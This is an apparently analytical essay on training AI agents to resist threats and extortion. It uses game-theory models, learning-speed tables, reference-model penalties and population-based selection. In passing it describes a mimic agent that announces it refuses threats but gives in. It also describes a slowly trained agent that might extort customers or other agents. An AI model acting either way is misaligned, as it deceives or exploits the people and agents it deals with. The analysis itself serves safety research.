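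Gale and colleagues argue that responders would be noisier than proposers, because people pay less attention when less is at stake. When almost nobody makes low offers, whether a responder would accept one hardly affects its payoff, but a proposer still has a lot to lose from a bad offer. When the researchers made noise depend on the stakes in this way, the usual offer was 9 in all sixteen runs they report that started from evenly mixed populations.

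### The noise has to lean towards refusing

Evenly split noise protects refusal only if an agent that pays half the time is still an unprofitable target. This holds in the two-offer ultimatum game, where a low offer beats a high one only if responders accept it more than two thirds of the time. In the toy threat game, threats become profitable once the agent pays more than a third of the time, and evenly split noise pushes it past that threshold. Gale and colleagues noticed the same limit in the ultimatum game. If a successful low offer brings the proposer 5 instead of 3, the threshold falls to two fifths, and refusal disappears however noisy the responders are, unless their noise makes them refuse much more often than accept.

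The calculation for the toy game, again with r = 1, shows how strongly the noise has to lean:

| Payment probability towards which the agent's noise pulls (m) | How many times noisier than the threat-makers the agent must be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 29 |
| 0.3 | About 520 |
| 0.33 or more | No amount is enough |

Random exploration is therefore a poor safeguard. Many reinforcement learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, a small reward for choosing actions unpredictably. With two possible actions, it pulls the agent towards choosing each half the time. This may have an effect like that of the noise in these models, though that is an inference. If it does, it makes the agent in the toy game more likely to end up paying.

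Experiments with people fit the idea that the threshold matters. Gale and colleagues discuss Prasnikar and Roth's work on the Best Shot game, in which two people contribute to a public good and each would rather the other made the large contribution. If the first mover contributes little, the second can punish this only by also contributing little, which leaves both worse off. Punishment deters the first mover only if the second gives in less than about 11% of the time, and evenly split noise leaves the rate far above that. In this game, Prasnikar and Roth's subjects behaved much as the subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts, but in the ultimatum game they did not.

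Noise can also have little effect if it favours responders that refuse too many offers. In the full ultimatum game, Gale and colleagues had as many as 95% of the noisy players insist on an even split, and the result hardly changed. Responders that refuse every offer below half the pie lose so much that learning removes them. An offer of 9 is sustained by a supply of responders that refuse offers slightly below it. Something similar should apply to threats of different sizes, so a developer would need the noise to favour refusal of the demands that threat-makers are most likely to make.

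Exact best-response learning removes the protection, because the learner switches completely to whichever action has the higher payoff, however small the difference. If even one threat-maker in a million threatens, paying is slightly better than refusing, so the agent switches to paying every time. Noise can sustain refusal only if learning slows as the difference in payoff shrinks, which Gale and colleagues expect of a wide range of smooth learning rules. A better optimiser could therefore make this form of co-training worse.

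Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. In the 1995 model, a player who changes strategy at random is equally likely to adopt any strategy, so random changes to a population that accepts low offers nearly always make it more demanding. Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these jumps with small steps up or down from the player's current strategy. Keeping offers at the same level then required much higher rates of random change. They conclude that most of the original effect came from this bias in the random changes, and much less from the fact that a player loses little by refusing a low offer.

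The randomness in ordinary gradient training of neural networks is probably closer to small steps than to jumps. If so, it would provide little of the steady pull towards refusal that noise provided in the 1995 model, and a developer would have to build that pull in.

No responder in these models benefits from being the type that refuses. Akdeniz and van Veelen contrast them with a model by Nowak and colleagues in which proposers can sometimes find out how little a particular responder will accept. Refusing a low offer still loses the responder money immediately, but a responder known for accepting low offers receives more of them. Refusing has no such advantage in the equations for p and x, because every threat-maker responds to the average payment probability.

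The empirical support is also weak. The mutation models predict that the higher a minimum demand is, the rarer it will be, but Akdeniz and van Veelen report that laboratory data don't show this pattern. So this kind of noise is probably not the main reason people refuse unfair offers, even if it could keep an artificial agent refusing them.

### A refusing reference model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy. If the reference model refuses threats, the penalty might have the same effect as noise that leans towards refusing. The argument that follows is inferred from the equations, and none of the studies discussed here tests it.

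The usual penalty is a strength β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For an agent that can only pay or refuse, training under this penalty stops when

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + (h − d)/β,

where p_ref is the reference model's payment probability. In the toy game, if the reference model pays 1% of the time, the agent stays below the threshold of one third as long as β is more than 5.1. If the reference model pays 10% of the time, β has to be more than 13.3.

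So the penalty can work better than noise. It sets the same ceiling on p however common threats are, because the agent incurs the penalty in the same encounters in which it would gain by giving in, and both effects weaken together as threats become rarer. An agent that starts near such a reference model keeps deterring threats even if the threat-makers are very noisy.

Unlike the deterrence threshold, the ceiling depends on the harm, h. Doubling the threatened harm in the toy game from 30 to 60 raises the required β from 5.1 to 12.8 for the reference model that pays 1% of the time. A threat-maker that can choose how much harm to threaten can therefore overpower the penalty. A developer could raise β further, but a strong penalty would also make it harder for the agent to learn anything else that the reference model doesn't already do.

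Once threats have stopped, a penalty computed only on encounters during training also can't prevent changes in how the agent would respond to a threat. To preserve refusal, the developer could keep recorded threats and apply the penalty to the agent's responses to those as well. The pull towards refusing would then continue when threats were rare, as it does with the noise in the ultimatum game.

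An experiment by Coletta and colleagues gives some idea of how a learning opponent adapts to an agent that refuses. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a human called Jerry, ten times for each possible split of the $10, and trained a network to copy the answers. This responder refused offers below 20%, and the proposer learned to offer $2 and keep $8. When they told GPT-4 that Jerry cared a lot about fairness, the proposer learned to offer the resulting responder about half.

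A proposer that learns will therefore raise its offers to a responder that refuses low ones. But the responder learned to refuse by imitating GPT-4, not by being rewarded for money, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would keep refusing under such a reward. If a reference model supplies the refusals in co-training, the threat-makers learn only that threatening this agent doesn't work, and the agent doesn't learn from them that refusing benefits it. Its resistance is then only as good as that of the model it started from.

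### Drift once threats are rare

If threats die out (x = 0), the equations have a resting point at every value of p. Training then can't distinguish an agent that would never pay from one that would pay three times in ten, even though the second is just below the threshold of one third.

Binmore and Samuelson (1999) analyse the general form of this problem in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*. Learning models often have connected sets of resting points that differ only in what players would do in situations that don't arise. Whether a population stays near such a set can depend critically on drift, the small disturbances that the basic model leaves out. They argue for including drift in the model, and give a condition under which it creates stable resting points near the set. Depending on its direction, drift can preserve or erode a population's refusal to give in to threats.

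A neural network could drift because training on unrelated tasks may make it forget how it responded to threats. While the payment probability drifts from 0.19 to 0.33, the agent's reward and the frequency of threats stay the same, so the drift isn't visible in either. Once the probability passes the threshold, threats are profitable on average and start to spread again. Each new threat also teaches the agent to pay more often, so learning speeds up the collapse instead of correcting the drift.

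Occasional random threats would reveal the drift, but with per-encounter reward they would also cause some of it, because each one teaches the agent that giving in loses it less than refusing. If threat-makers make a tenth as many random threats, this part of the drift takes ten times as long but goes in the same direction. An agent that learns from its total score over many encounters might treat a random threat as a test and refuse it, but an agent can't learn to do this from per-encounter reward.

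Drift is hard to predict because the theory does not specify its source. Uriarte (2003) makes this criticism of Binmore and Samuelson's work in *A Model of Evolutionary Drift* and proposes a source. In his model, some players consider how many others use their strategy and rarely abandon a common one. This kind of drift can stabilise resting points that the original theory couldn't. A similar effect in co-training would require agents that copy one another, or a training method that resists changes to behaviour most agents share.

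*Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* describes an earlier ultimatum-game model by Seymour that was also sensitive to detail. Depending on the form and strength of the mutations, its outcome could be far from the subgame-perfect one. Even where noise favours refusal, the effect may not last. Gale and colleagues expect that random shocks would eventually carry a population to the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but over a period far too long to matter in laboratory experiments. Training runs can include far more interactions than laboratory experiments, so developers can't dismiss this possibility as easily.

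### Populations in which learners differ

Recent work shows that simultaneous learning can also end well, at least in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners that all played one another. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raised the other player's by 1. Each learner's strategy consisted of two probabilities: reciprocity, its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and forgiveness, its chance of cooperating after the other player defected. At each step, all the learners changed their strategies at the same time, each in the direction that would most increase its own long-run payoff.

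When everyone learned at the same rate, the whole population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied widely around the same average, it ended up playing generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. The learners were equally selfish in both cases, and their payoffs covered the entire repeated game. So learners that treat each other's current strategies as fixed can still reach a bad outcome, even when their payoffs include later rounds.

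Populations with mixed learning rates and those with a uniform rate both began by losing nearly all their forgiveness. Fast learners also lost much of their reciprocity, but some slow learners still had theirs when forgiveness reached its minimum. Cooperating is profitable against players that reciprocate strongly enough, and enough of them remained in the mixed population to reverse the trend. The outcome was already largely settled when forgiveness was at its lowest. Switching everyone in the mixed population to the same low learning rate at that point still led to cooperation, while introducing varied rates into the uniform population did not.

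The mixed populations were also more robust. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied ones. Only the mixed populations returned to almost perfect reciprocity, and they did so every time. In a large population, small random errors in learning could substitute for varied learning rates. But two learners with such errors, paired only with each other, still ended in mutual defection, which is discouraging for training one agent against one threat-maker.

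The learners could not adopt extortion strategies, and Wolfe and Plotkin say that including them might change the result. Differences between the games also limit what the finding implies for threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, the direction of learning reverses once enough other players reciprocate, but in the threat game with per-encounter reward, paying is the better response to a threat no matter how many other agents refuse. Slow learners can therefore only delay the rise in payments, and refusal survives only if threats die out before they have learned to pay too.

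## How the relative speed of learning decides who gives way

Whether slow learners can hold out long enough depends on how quickly the threat-makers adapt. While the payment probability p is below the deterrence threshold, the threat-makers learn to threaten less often and the agent learns to pay more often. If the threat-makers learn much faster, threats disappear while the agent is still refusing most of them. If the agent learns faster, p is likely to pass the threshold before the threats disappear.

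A side that adapts slowly therefore affects its opponent in much the same way as a side that has committed itself, even if it has no foresight. Its behaviour hardly changes, so the faster side adjusts to it.

### The threat game at different speeds

The quantity that stays constant during training shows how much speed matters. Suppose half the threat-makers threaten at the start. In the toy game, threats then die out only if p starts below one third and

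6.75p(1 − p)² < 0.5^(4r),

where r is again the agent's learning speed relative to the threat-makers'. These figures are a calculation from that condition:

| Agent's learning speed | Threats die out if its starting payment probability is below | Final payment probability of an agent that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times faster | One in seven million | 100% |
| Equal | 0.9% | 100% |
| 5 times slower | 11% | 25% |
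| 20 times slower | 20% | 12% |
| Frozen | 33% | 10% |

If the agent and the threat-makers learn at the same speed, the agent has to refuse more than 99 threats in 100 from the outset. If the agent learns 20 times more slowly, refusing four in five is enough. The deterrence threshold is one third in every row. Speed only changes which starting points lead to which outcome, not the outcomes themselves. *From friend to foe and back* describes the same pattern in a biological model of hosts and partners that can help or harm each other.

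The best learning speed for the agent in this table is zero, because per-encounter reward teaches it only to pay. Slow learning can keep an agent refusing only if it starts out refusing. An agent that starts out paying half the time ends up paying every time at any speed above zero. If the developer freezes it, it keeps paying half the time, which is still enough to make threats profitable.

Speed depends on more than the learning rate. In the equations, r always appears multiplied by h − d. Raising the threatened harm from 30 to 60 increases h − d from 20 to 50, which has the same effect on the outcome as making the agent learn two and a half times as fast. For an agent that learns 5 times more slowly than the threat-makers, this lowers the highest safe starting point from 11% to 4%. Threat-makers that can choose how much harm to threaten can therefore offset some of the effect of the agent's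 slower learning.

How fast a group learns also depends on how often it meets the other group. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) builds on an observation by Bruner about bargaining between social groups. Members of a minority often meet members of the majority, while most majority members rarely meet anyone from the minority. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority faster than the majority learns to deal with the minority, and in O'Connor's simulations this difference alone tends to leave the minority with less.

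Co-training can easily create the same imbalance. An agent that rotates among fifty threat-makers has fifty encounters for every one that a single threat-maker has. If all of them learn equally much from an encounter, the agent learns fifty times faster than each threat-maker, when the threat-makers should be the faster learners. A developer could correct this by updating the agent less often or by letting the threat-makers share what they learn.

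### The Red King effect

Biologists have usually assumed that species benefit from evolving fast, which they call the Red Queen effect. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) used evolutionary game theory to study how two species divide the benefits of a mutualism, a relationship that helps both. They concluded that the slower-evolving species is instead likely to get more than its share. In a book chapter with the same main title, they explain that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species, which lets it commit to threats and so bargain more effectively.

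O'Connor compares this to an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A slow species similarly can't adapt in time, while its faster partner benefits in the short term by giving way.

Damore and Gore (2011) made the comparison with commitment exact in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*. They modelled hosts that each interact only with their own group of symbionts, the smaller organisms that live with them. If the symbionts evolve much faster than the hosts, the two species reach the same outcome as in a game where the host moves first and the symbionts respond.

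The side that moves first in the threat game gets the equilibrium it prefers, which is no threats for the agent and payment every time for the threat-makers. The slower learner in effect moves first, because the other side adapts to it. A threat-maker learns slowly if it has a long memory or if the developer has lowered its learning rate to keep training stable. A threat-maker that never learns has the greatest advantage.

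### Games in which the faster side wins

The Red King effect depends on the payoffs. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the game that Bergstrom and Lachmann used, in which each side can insist or yield. If one side insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, each gets 0, and if both yield, each gets v. Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that the slower side has the advantage when v is above 1, and the faster side when v is below 1.

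A short calculation explains the reversal. Insisting does better than yielding only if fewer than (2 − v)/(3 − v) of the other population insist, which is one third for v = 1.5 and two thirds for v = 0. Suppose v = 1.5 and every starting point is equally likely. In four ninths of cases, more than a third of each population insists at first, so both start learning to yield. The faster one tends to yield first, and the slower one then does better by insisting. In one ninth of cases, both start learning to insist, and the faster one tends to win. In the other four ninths, one population learns to insist and the other to yield, so speed makes no difference and each wins half the time. An extremely slow population therefore gets its way from two thirds of the starting points. With v = 0, both populations start learning to yield in only one ninth of cases and to insist in four ninths, so the extremely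 slow population gets its way from only one third.

Who gives way also depends on the amounts that players can demand. O'Connor simulated two populations dividing 10 units, where each player demands a low, an equal or a high share. When the possible demands were 4, 5 and 6, the slower population was more likely to end up with 6. If the low demand is below 3, the faster population has the advantage. In both cases the advantage has an upper limit, however large the difference in speed.

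Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards for joint cooperation and group size also affected which species did better. In one of their models, where one species evolved eight times more slowly than the other, the faster species got the larger share until the researchers added a sufficiently large reward for joint cooperation, after which the slower species got more. A slow host did well when it faced many symbionts on its own, but fast symbionts did better when many hosts interacted with many symbionts.

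In the toy threat game, learning slowly never hurts the agent. When p is below the threshold, both sides are learning to yield, which favours the slower one. When p is above it, the threat-makers are learning to insist and the agent is learning to yield, so the agent loses at any speed. The two sides never both learn to insist, whatever the starting point, because an agent rewarded per encounter never learns to refuse. An agent whose score covers many encounters might learn to refuse, and learning faster could then help it. The advice to slow the agent down applies to per-encounter reward and may be wrong when the score covers many encounters.

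Being slow is also a handicap when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Damore and Gore found this for hosts and parasites, and Veller and colleagues found that faster evolution of any kind helps in such contests. A parasite that evolves quickly can exploit whatever defence a slow host has. Speed may not settle every such contest, though. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* gives numerical examples in which either species can be ahead. If threat-makers can search for kinds of threat that the agent doesn't recognise, part of the threat game becomes a contest like this, and a frozen agent can't learn to recognise the ones they find.

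In the short run, Veller and colleagues' finite populations behaved much as Bergstrom and Lachmann's equations predict. In the long run, rare mutations moved both populations back and forth between the two outcomes, and the starting point stopped mattering. In mutualisms, having longer generations then gave neither side an advantage. How strongly each population responded to differences in payoff still mattered, but in the opposite direction from the short run. Similarly, a low learning rate may affect only where training settles first, and the early advantage could disappear if large random changes later move the agent and the threat-makers between equilibria.

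### Slow hosts that extort their symbionts

A slow agent may do more than resist extortion. In their 2013 paper on extortion strategies, Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with its own 20 symbionts. Hosts and symbionts played an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3, so mutual cooperation gave each player 2. Each player's strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. More successful players reproduced more often, and 5% of offspring differed slightly from their parents. New symbionts stayed with their parent's host, and new hosts acquired symbionts from other hosts. All players began by cooperating unconditionally, and the simulation ran for 2,000 host generations.

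When hosts and symbionts evolved at similar speeds, both ended up always defecting and neither could extort the other. Hilbe and his colleagues then let the symbionts evolve 200 times faster. At first the symbionts gained, because they could quickly stop cooperating with hosts that still cooperated. Over time, the hosts adopted extortion strategies, which forced the symbionts to cooperate. The hosts' average payoff eventually rose above 2 a round, more than under mutual cooperation, while the symbionts' was close to zero. The hosts' surplus was more than ten times the symbionts'. These results come from two runs that the paper presents as typical.

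Extortion needs two separate populations as well as a difference in speed. In a single large population, successful extortioners increasingly meet one another, and two extortioners leave each other with no surplus. Hosts avoid this because they play only against symbionts. But a host whose partners always cooperate can gain more by always defecting. If hosts switch to defecting as fast as symbionts respond, the symbionts stop cooperating and the extortion collapses. If symbionts respond much faster, a host that always defects soon has partners that defect too, so extortion remains the better strategy.

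A developer who follows the speed calculation will make one of the two co-trained populations learn much more slowly than the other. In the toy game this is harmless, because the agent can only pay or refuse. But an agent that can also make demands, and has learned slowly among fast-adapting partners, might treat customers or other agents the way the hosts treated their symbionts. So a developer who slows an agent down to protect it should also test what it demands from partners that adapt quickly. An agent that adapts quickly can itself be extorted, as happened in the experiment by Weis and colleagues to the agent that adapted within each episode.

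### Players that never give way

The extreme case is a player that doesn't learn at all. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, study "unbending" strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. One example is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. An extortioner takes χ times the other player's surplus for itself, and against an unbending strategy it earns less as it raises χ. If the unbending player's strategy is fixed and the extortioner adapts to increase its own payoff, the extortioner lowers χ towards 1, an even split.

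Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, use an unbending strategy that machine learning had produced. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after it has exploited the other player. It cooperates about 52% of the time after the other player has exploited it, and about 12% of the time after mutual defection. The table shows the average payoffs per round when this strategy and an unconditional cooperator each meet Press and Dyson's extortioner with χ = 3. The payoffs against the unbending strategy are a calculation from the published probabilities:

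| Player facing the extortioner | Player's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Unbending strategy | 1.30 | 1.91 |

If the extortioner switched to fair terms, both it and the unbending player would average 3, so an extortioner that can learn has a strong reason to switch. Until it does, the unbending player loses about 0.6 a round by not giving in, and still earns less than the extortioner. When Chen and colleagues had unbending players, extortioners and unconditional cooperators compete on a grid of 100 players, the unbending strategy became the most common. Extortioners with χ = 4 made up less than a third of the population.

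An adaptive opponent doesn't always learn to cooperate fairly. Chen and Fu prove that fair cooperation is always the best reply to one class of unbending strategies if the benefit of cooperating is at least about 1.62 times its cost. With a lower ratio, always defecting can be better. Even when fair cooperation is best, an opponent's payoff can fall before it rises as it learns to cooperate. In one of their examples, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, an opponent that never cooperates after a defection must cooperate after at least one in five cooperations before cooperating more raises its payoff. A learner that starts close to always defecting and changes in small steps can therefore stay there. Opponents that already use an extortion strategy of this simple kind cooperate often enough that cooperating more raises their payoff.

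These results support the last row of the speed table, although the opponent has a different incentive to give way. The unbending player still cooperates on fair terms, so its opponent can do better by accepting them, whereas a threat-maker that gives up only avoids further losses.

### People facing fixed extortioners

Press and Dyson pointed out that refusing an extortioner that never changes can't improve its terms. In the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014, *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*) tested how people respond to such an extortioner. Each of 60 volunteers from a first-year biology course played 60 rounds against one of four fixed computer programs, which were strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, strongly generous and mildly generous. The players didn't know that they faced a program or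 how long the game would last. Mutual cooperation paid each side €0.30 a round and mutual defection €0.10. A lone defector got €0.50 and a lone cooperator got nothing.

Full cooperation was the best reply to all four programs. People cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34.2% with the extortionate ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, a change that could have been due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous one.

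The programs' earnings reflected this:

| Program | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they faced. But the strongly extortionate one would have earned about €0.37 a round if people had cooperated fully, so their resistance roughly halved its income. When people cooperated ten percentage points less, they lost €0.011 a round and the strong extortioner lost €0.029. Hilbe and his colleagues regard this as costly punishment and think a concern for fairness is the likely motive, since the generous programs were just as hard to figure out.

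A larger experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, qualifies this. In it, 256 students played either 60 or 500 rounds against the strongly extortionate or the strongly generous program, and only half knew that their opponent was a computer program. Extortion outscored generosity only when people knew they were playing a program and played 500 rounds. It then averaged 2.94 a round against 2.26 for generosity, in a game where mutual cooperation scores 3. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, but there was no such rise among people who played 500 rounds without knowing.

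So more time to learn wasn't enough to make people give in. Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness and reciprocity when they face a machine. A trained agent that didn't care about either would probably behave more like the students who knew they were facing a machine, and give in once it had enough experience. If it resisted a fixed threat-maker, the reason would have to be something other than the payoffs in that game.

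Even an extortioner that can change may not respond to resistance. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played both roles, and some could win a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partner. Excluding the bonus, players who behaved like extortioners earned less than generous players in a group without bonuses, because their partners often defected in response. The bonus more than made up for this, and they didn't become more cooperative. Power over the partner can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners, and those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Refusal can therefore fail even against a fast-learning threat-maker if it has another source of reward or can easily find a more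 compliant target.

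## Selection among agents that each face their own threat-makers

Slowing an agent's learning can keep it refusing threats, but it can't teach refusal to an agent that gives in. Teaching refusal requires a training signal that reflects the threats refusal prevents. One way to provide this is for the developer to create many different agents, let threat-makers adapt to each, and keep the agents that do best afterwards, instead of adjusting an agent after every encounter. An agent that threat-makers have learned to leave alone then does better than one they have learned to exploit, even though no single encounter rewards refusing.

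### Population-based training

Population-based training is a standard way to select among neural networks while they are still learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer normally fixes before training. Several networks train in parallel with different hyperparameters, and the algorithm periodically measures their performance. It replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a network that has fallen behind with those of a better one, changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, and continues training.

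The 2017 experiments covered video games, machine translation and image generation. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) credit the method with later successes, including human-level play in Quake III Capture the Flag and grandmaster-level play in StarCraft II.

The measure that decides which networks survive can differ from the one they learn from. Jaderberg and his colleagues illustrate this with two networks, each with two numbers that start at 0.9 and should shrink to zero. A network's true score is 1.2 minus the sum of the squares of its numbers, but one network's learning signal depends only on the first number and the other's only on the second. If the networks train separately, each ends with a score of about 0.4. If they can copy each other and change their settings, a network that has shrunk one number can be copied, and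 the copy can then shrink the other. Per-encounter reward is a similarly incomplete learning signal.

### A version for threats

Adapted to the threat game, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Create a population of candidate agents whose payment probabilities differ widely, including some that refuse almost every threat.
2. Give each candidate its own threat-makers. All the groups start with the same expectations and the same spread of costs.
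3. Freeze the candidates and let the threat-makers learn until they threaten at a steady rate.
4. Score each candidate on its average return over a further run of encounters, counting those in which nobody threatens it.
5. Replace the lowest scorers with copies of the highest.
6. Vary the copies, mostly by small amounts but sometimes by large ones.
7. Reset the threat-makers and start again from step 3.

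Steps 3 to 5 contain an inner loop, in which threat-makers adapt, and an outer loop, which selects among the candidates based on the results. Ordinary population-based training would also keep updating the candidates between rounds of selection. Here, if those updates used per-encounter reward, they would push every candidate towards giving in to threats, and selection would have to keep reversing that effect.

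The reset in step 7 prevents a copy from benefiting from its parent's reputation. Suppose a refuser has deterred its threat-makers, and a copy inherits those threat-makers along with the refuser's weights. If the copy happens to have changed into an agent that pays, it will face almost no threats and outscore its parent until the threat-makers find out.

The closest published algorithm is in *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022). In its inner loop, a learning player starts from random parameters and adapts over 50 steps to a player whose strategy stays fixed. The fixed player's score is its total return over those 50 steps. The outer loop then changes the fixed player's strategy to raise this score, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. One variant calculates the change by differentiating through the other player's learning, as other gradient methods with the same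 aim do. Another variant, an evolution strategy, needs only the scores. It makes 256 randomly altered copies of the fixed player's strategy, runs an inner loop for each, and moves the strategy towards the copies that scored well.

Balaguer and his colleagues tested both variants on twelve two-player games. The resulting strategies did as well as the best standard alternative in eleven, and significantly better in the prisoner's dilemma. In another game, an agent learned to divide a common fund among four players to raise their total earnings. It had trained only with simulated players, but it also outperformed standard rules with groups of people. So an outer loop can find strategies that work through their effect on learners. However, the twelve games are symmetric, so none pits a player that can threaten against one that can only pay or refuse.

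### What the score includes

The toy game shows how this score differs from per-encounter reward. The calculation assumes that the threat-makers have finished adapting, so they threaten in every encounter if threats are profitable and in a random 2% of encounters if not. The agent's score is q(20p − 30), where q is the share of encounters with a threat. The table gives this score for threat-makers that all have k = 5, and for threat-makers whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

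| Payment probability p | Score if k = 5 | Score if k varies from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.9 | −12 | −12 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.4 | −22 | −14.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.48 | −10.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.56 | −3.6 |
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Always refusing now beats always paying by 9.4 per encounter, because the score compares agents that receive different numbers of threats.

This also answers Christiano's objection that the extra demands come too late for a learning algorithm to connect them with an earlier payment. Selection compares the agents' totals after the threat-makers have responded, so it works without tracing any demand back to its cause.

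### Scoring too early or sharing threat-makers

The result depends on that wait. A threat-maker with λ = 0.95 that starts out expecting payment gives up after 22 refusals. Over the first 50 encounters, an agent that always refuses loses an average of 13.5 per encounter, while one that always pays loses 10, so selection would remove the refuser. A score that starts with the first encounter favours refusal only if it covers at least 69 encounters.

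When threat-makers start out peaceful, early scoring still favours paying. While only 2% of encounters contain a threat, an agent that always pays loses 0.2 per encounter and one that always refuses loses 0.6.

Selection on short-term performance causes a similar problem in ordinary training. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that population-based training is greedy and can do badly when it chooses learning rates by current accuracy. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it, and the resulting network ends up better than one trained with whichever settings perform best at each early comparison.

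A longer wait doesn't help if all the candidates share a pool of threat-makers that can't tell them apart, because refusal is then a public good. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) gives a more general result. It uses what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine how people behave but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. If randomly matched players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium is stable. An equilibrium is strict if any player that departs from it alone does worse.

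In the toy game, the equilibrium with constant threats and payments is strict, but the peaceful one isn't, because an agent that nobody threatens loses nothing by becoming willing to pay. Dekel and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly, since their model has one population rather than two. But it suggests that anonymity may stabilize the equilibrium with threats rather than the peaceful one.

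*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) repeats the point that anonymous random matching weakly favours players that simply maximise their material payoff. It describes observable signals as one way to avoid this, because they let others respond to a player's commitments. However, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) notes that these results are vulnerable to mimics, which signal an unusual preference without acting on it. In the threat game, a mimic would claim to refuse every threat but give in when threatened. If threat-makers believed the claim, the mimic would lose only 0.2 per encounter, and selection would favour it over real refusers. Threat-makers in step 3 should therefore ignore an agent's announcements and learn from how it responds to threats.

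### Getting from paying to refusing

Even with a correct score, a paying agent that refuses slightly more often does worse until it refuses often enough to deter threats. If copies differ only slightly from their parents, selection therefore removes every copy that refuses more, and the population ends up always paying.

The developer can avoid this by including refusers at the start, perhaps by instructing some candidates to refuse or fine-tuning them on examples. One refuser is enough if the scores are accurate. Suppose each round replaces the two lowest scorers in a population of eight with copies of the best. A single refuser and its descendants then make up the whole population after four rounds, provided none of the copies reverts to paying. Large random changes can also produce a refuser. A copy whose payment probability is chosen completely at random has a one in three chance of being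 below the threshold.

Starting with a refuser doesn't assume the conclusion, because selection can still remove the refuser. If the threat-makers kept threatening, it would score −30 and disappear. A penalty for departing from a refusing reference model, by contrast, would protect refusal from evidence against it.

Evolution strategies depend less on a lucky copy, because they move the agent according to how its altered copies do on average. Suppose the random changes have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so that a payment probability of 50% typically becomes something between 27% and 73%. By calculation, an agent facing threat-makers with k = 5 then moves towards refusal if it initially pays less than about 66% of the time. With changes a tenth as large, that threshold falls to about 39%. Smaller changes make each step safer but reduce the chance that any copy refuses often enough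 to show that refusal works.

Varying the threat-makers' costs removes part of the obstacle. With k spread between 0 and 10, each reduction in the payment probability below one half deters more threat-makers, so the score improves steadily instead of jumping at one third. Any population that pays less than half the time can then reach full refusal in small steps, but one that always pays still needs a large change or a refuser to copy.

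### Giving in just rarely enough

Among agents that already refuse most threats, selection against a single kind of threat-maker favours paying slightly more often. In the table, the agent that pays 30% of the time does better than the one that never pays, because it avoids some of the harm from random threats. The best rate of paying is just below one third, but an agent at that rate has no margin for error. If it later meets threat-makers with k = 4, its losses rise from 0.48 to 24 per encounter.

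*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends this position. It takes from a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky the rule that an agent should accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough to make the demand unprofitable. In an ultimatum game over $10, where an even split is fair, the agent would accept an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who keeps $6 if the agent accepts, then averages slightly less than the $5 that a fair offer would have brought. The agent would accept an offer of $1 with a probability slightly below 5/9.

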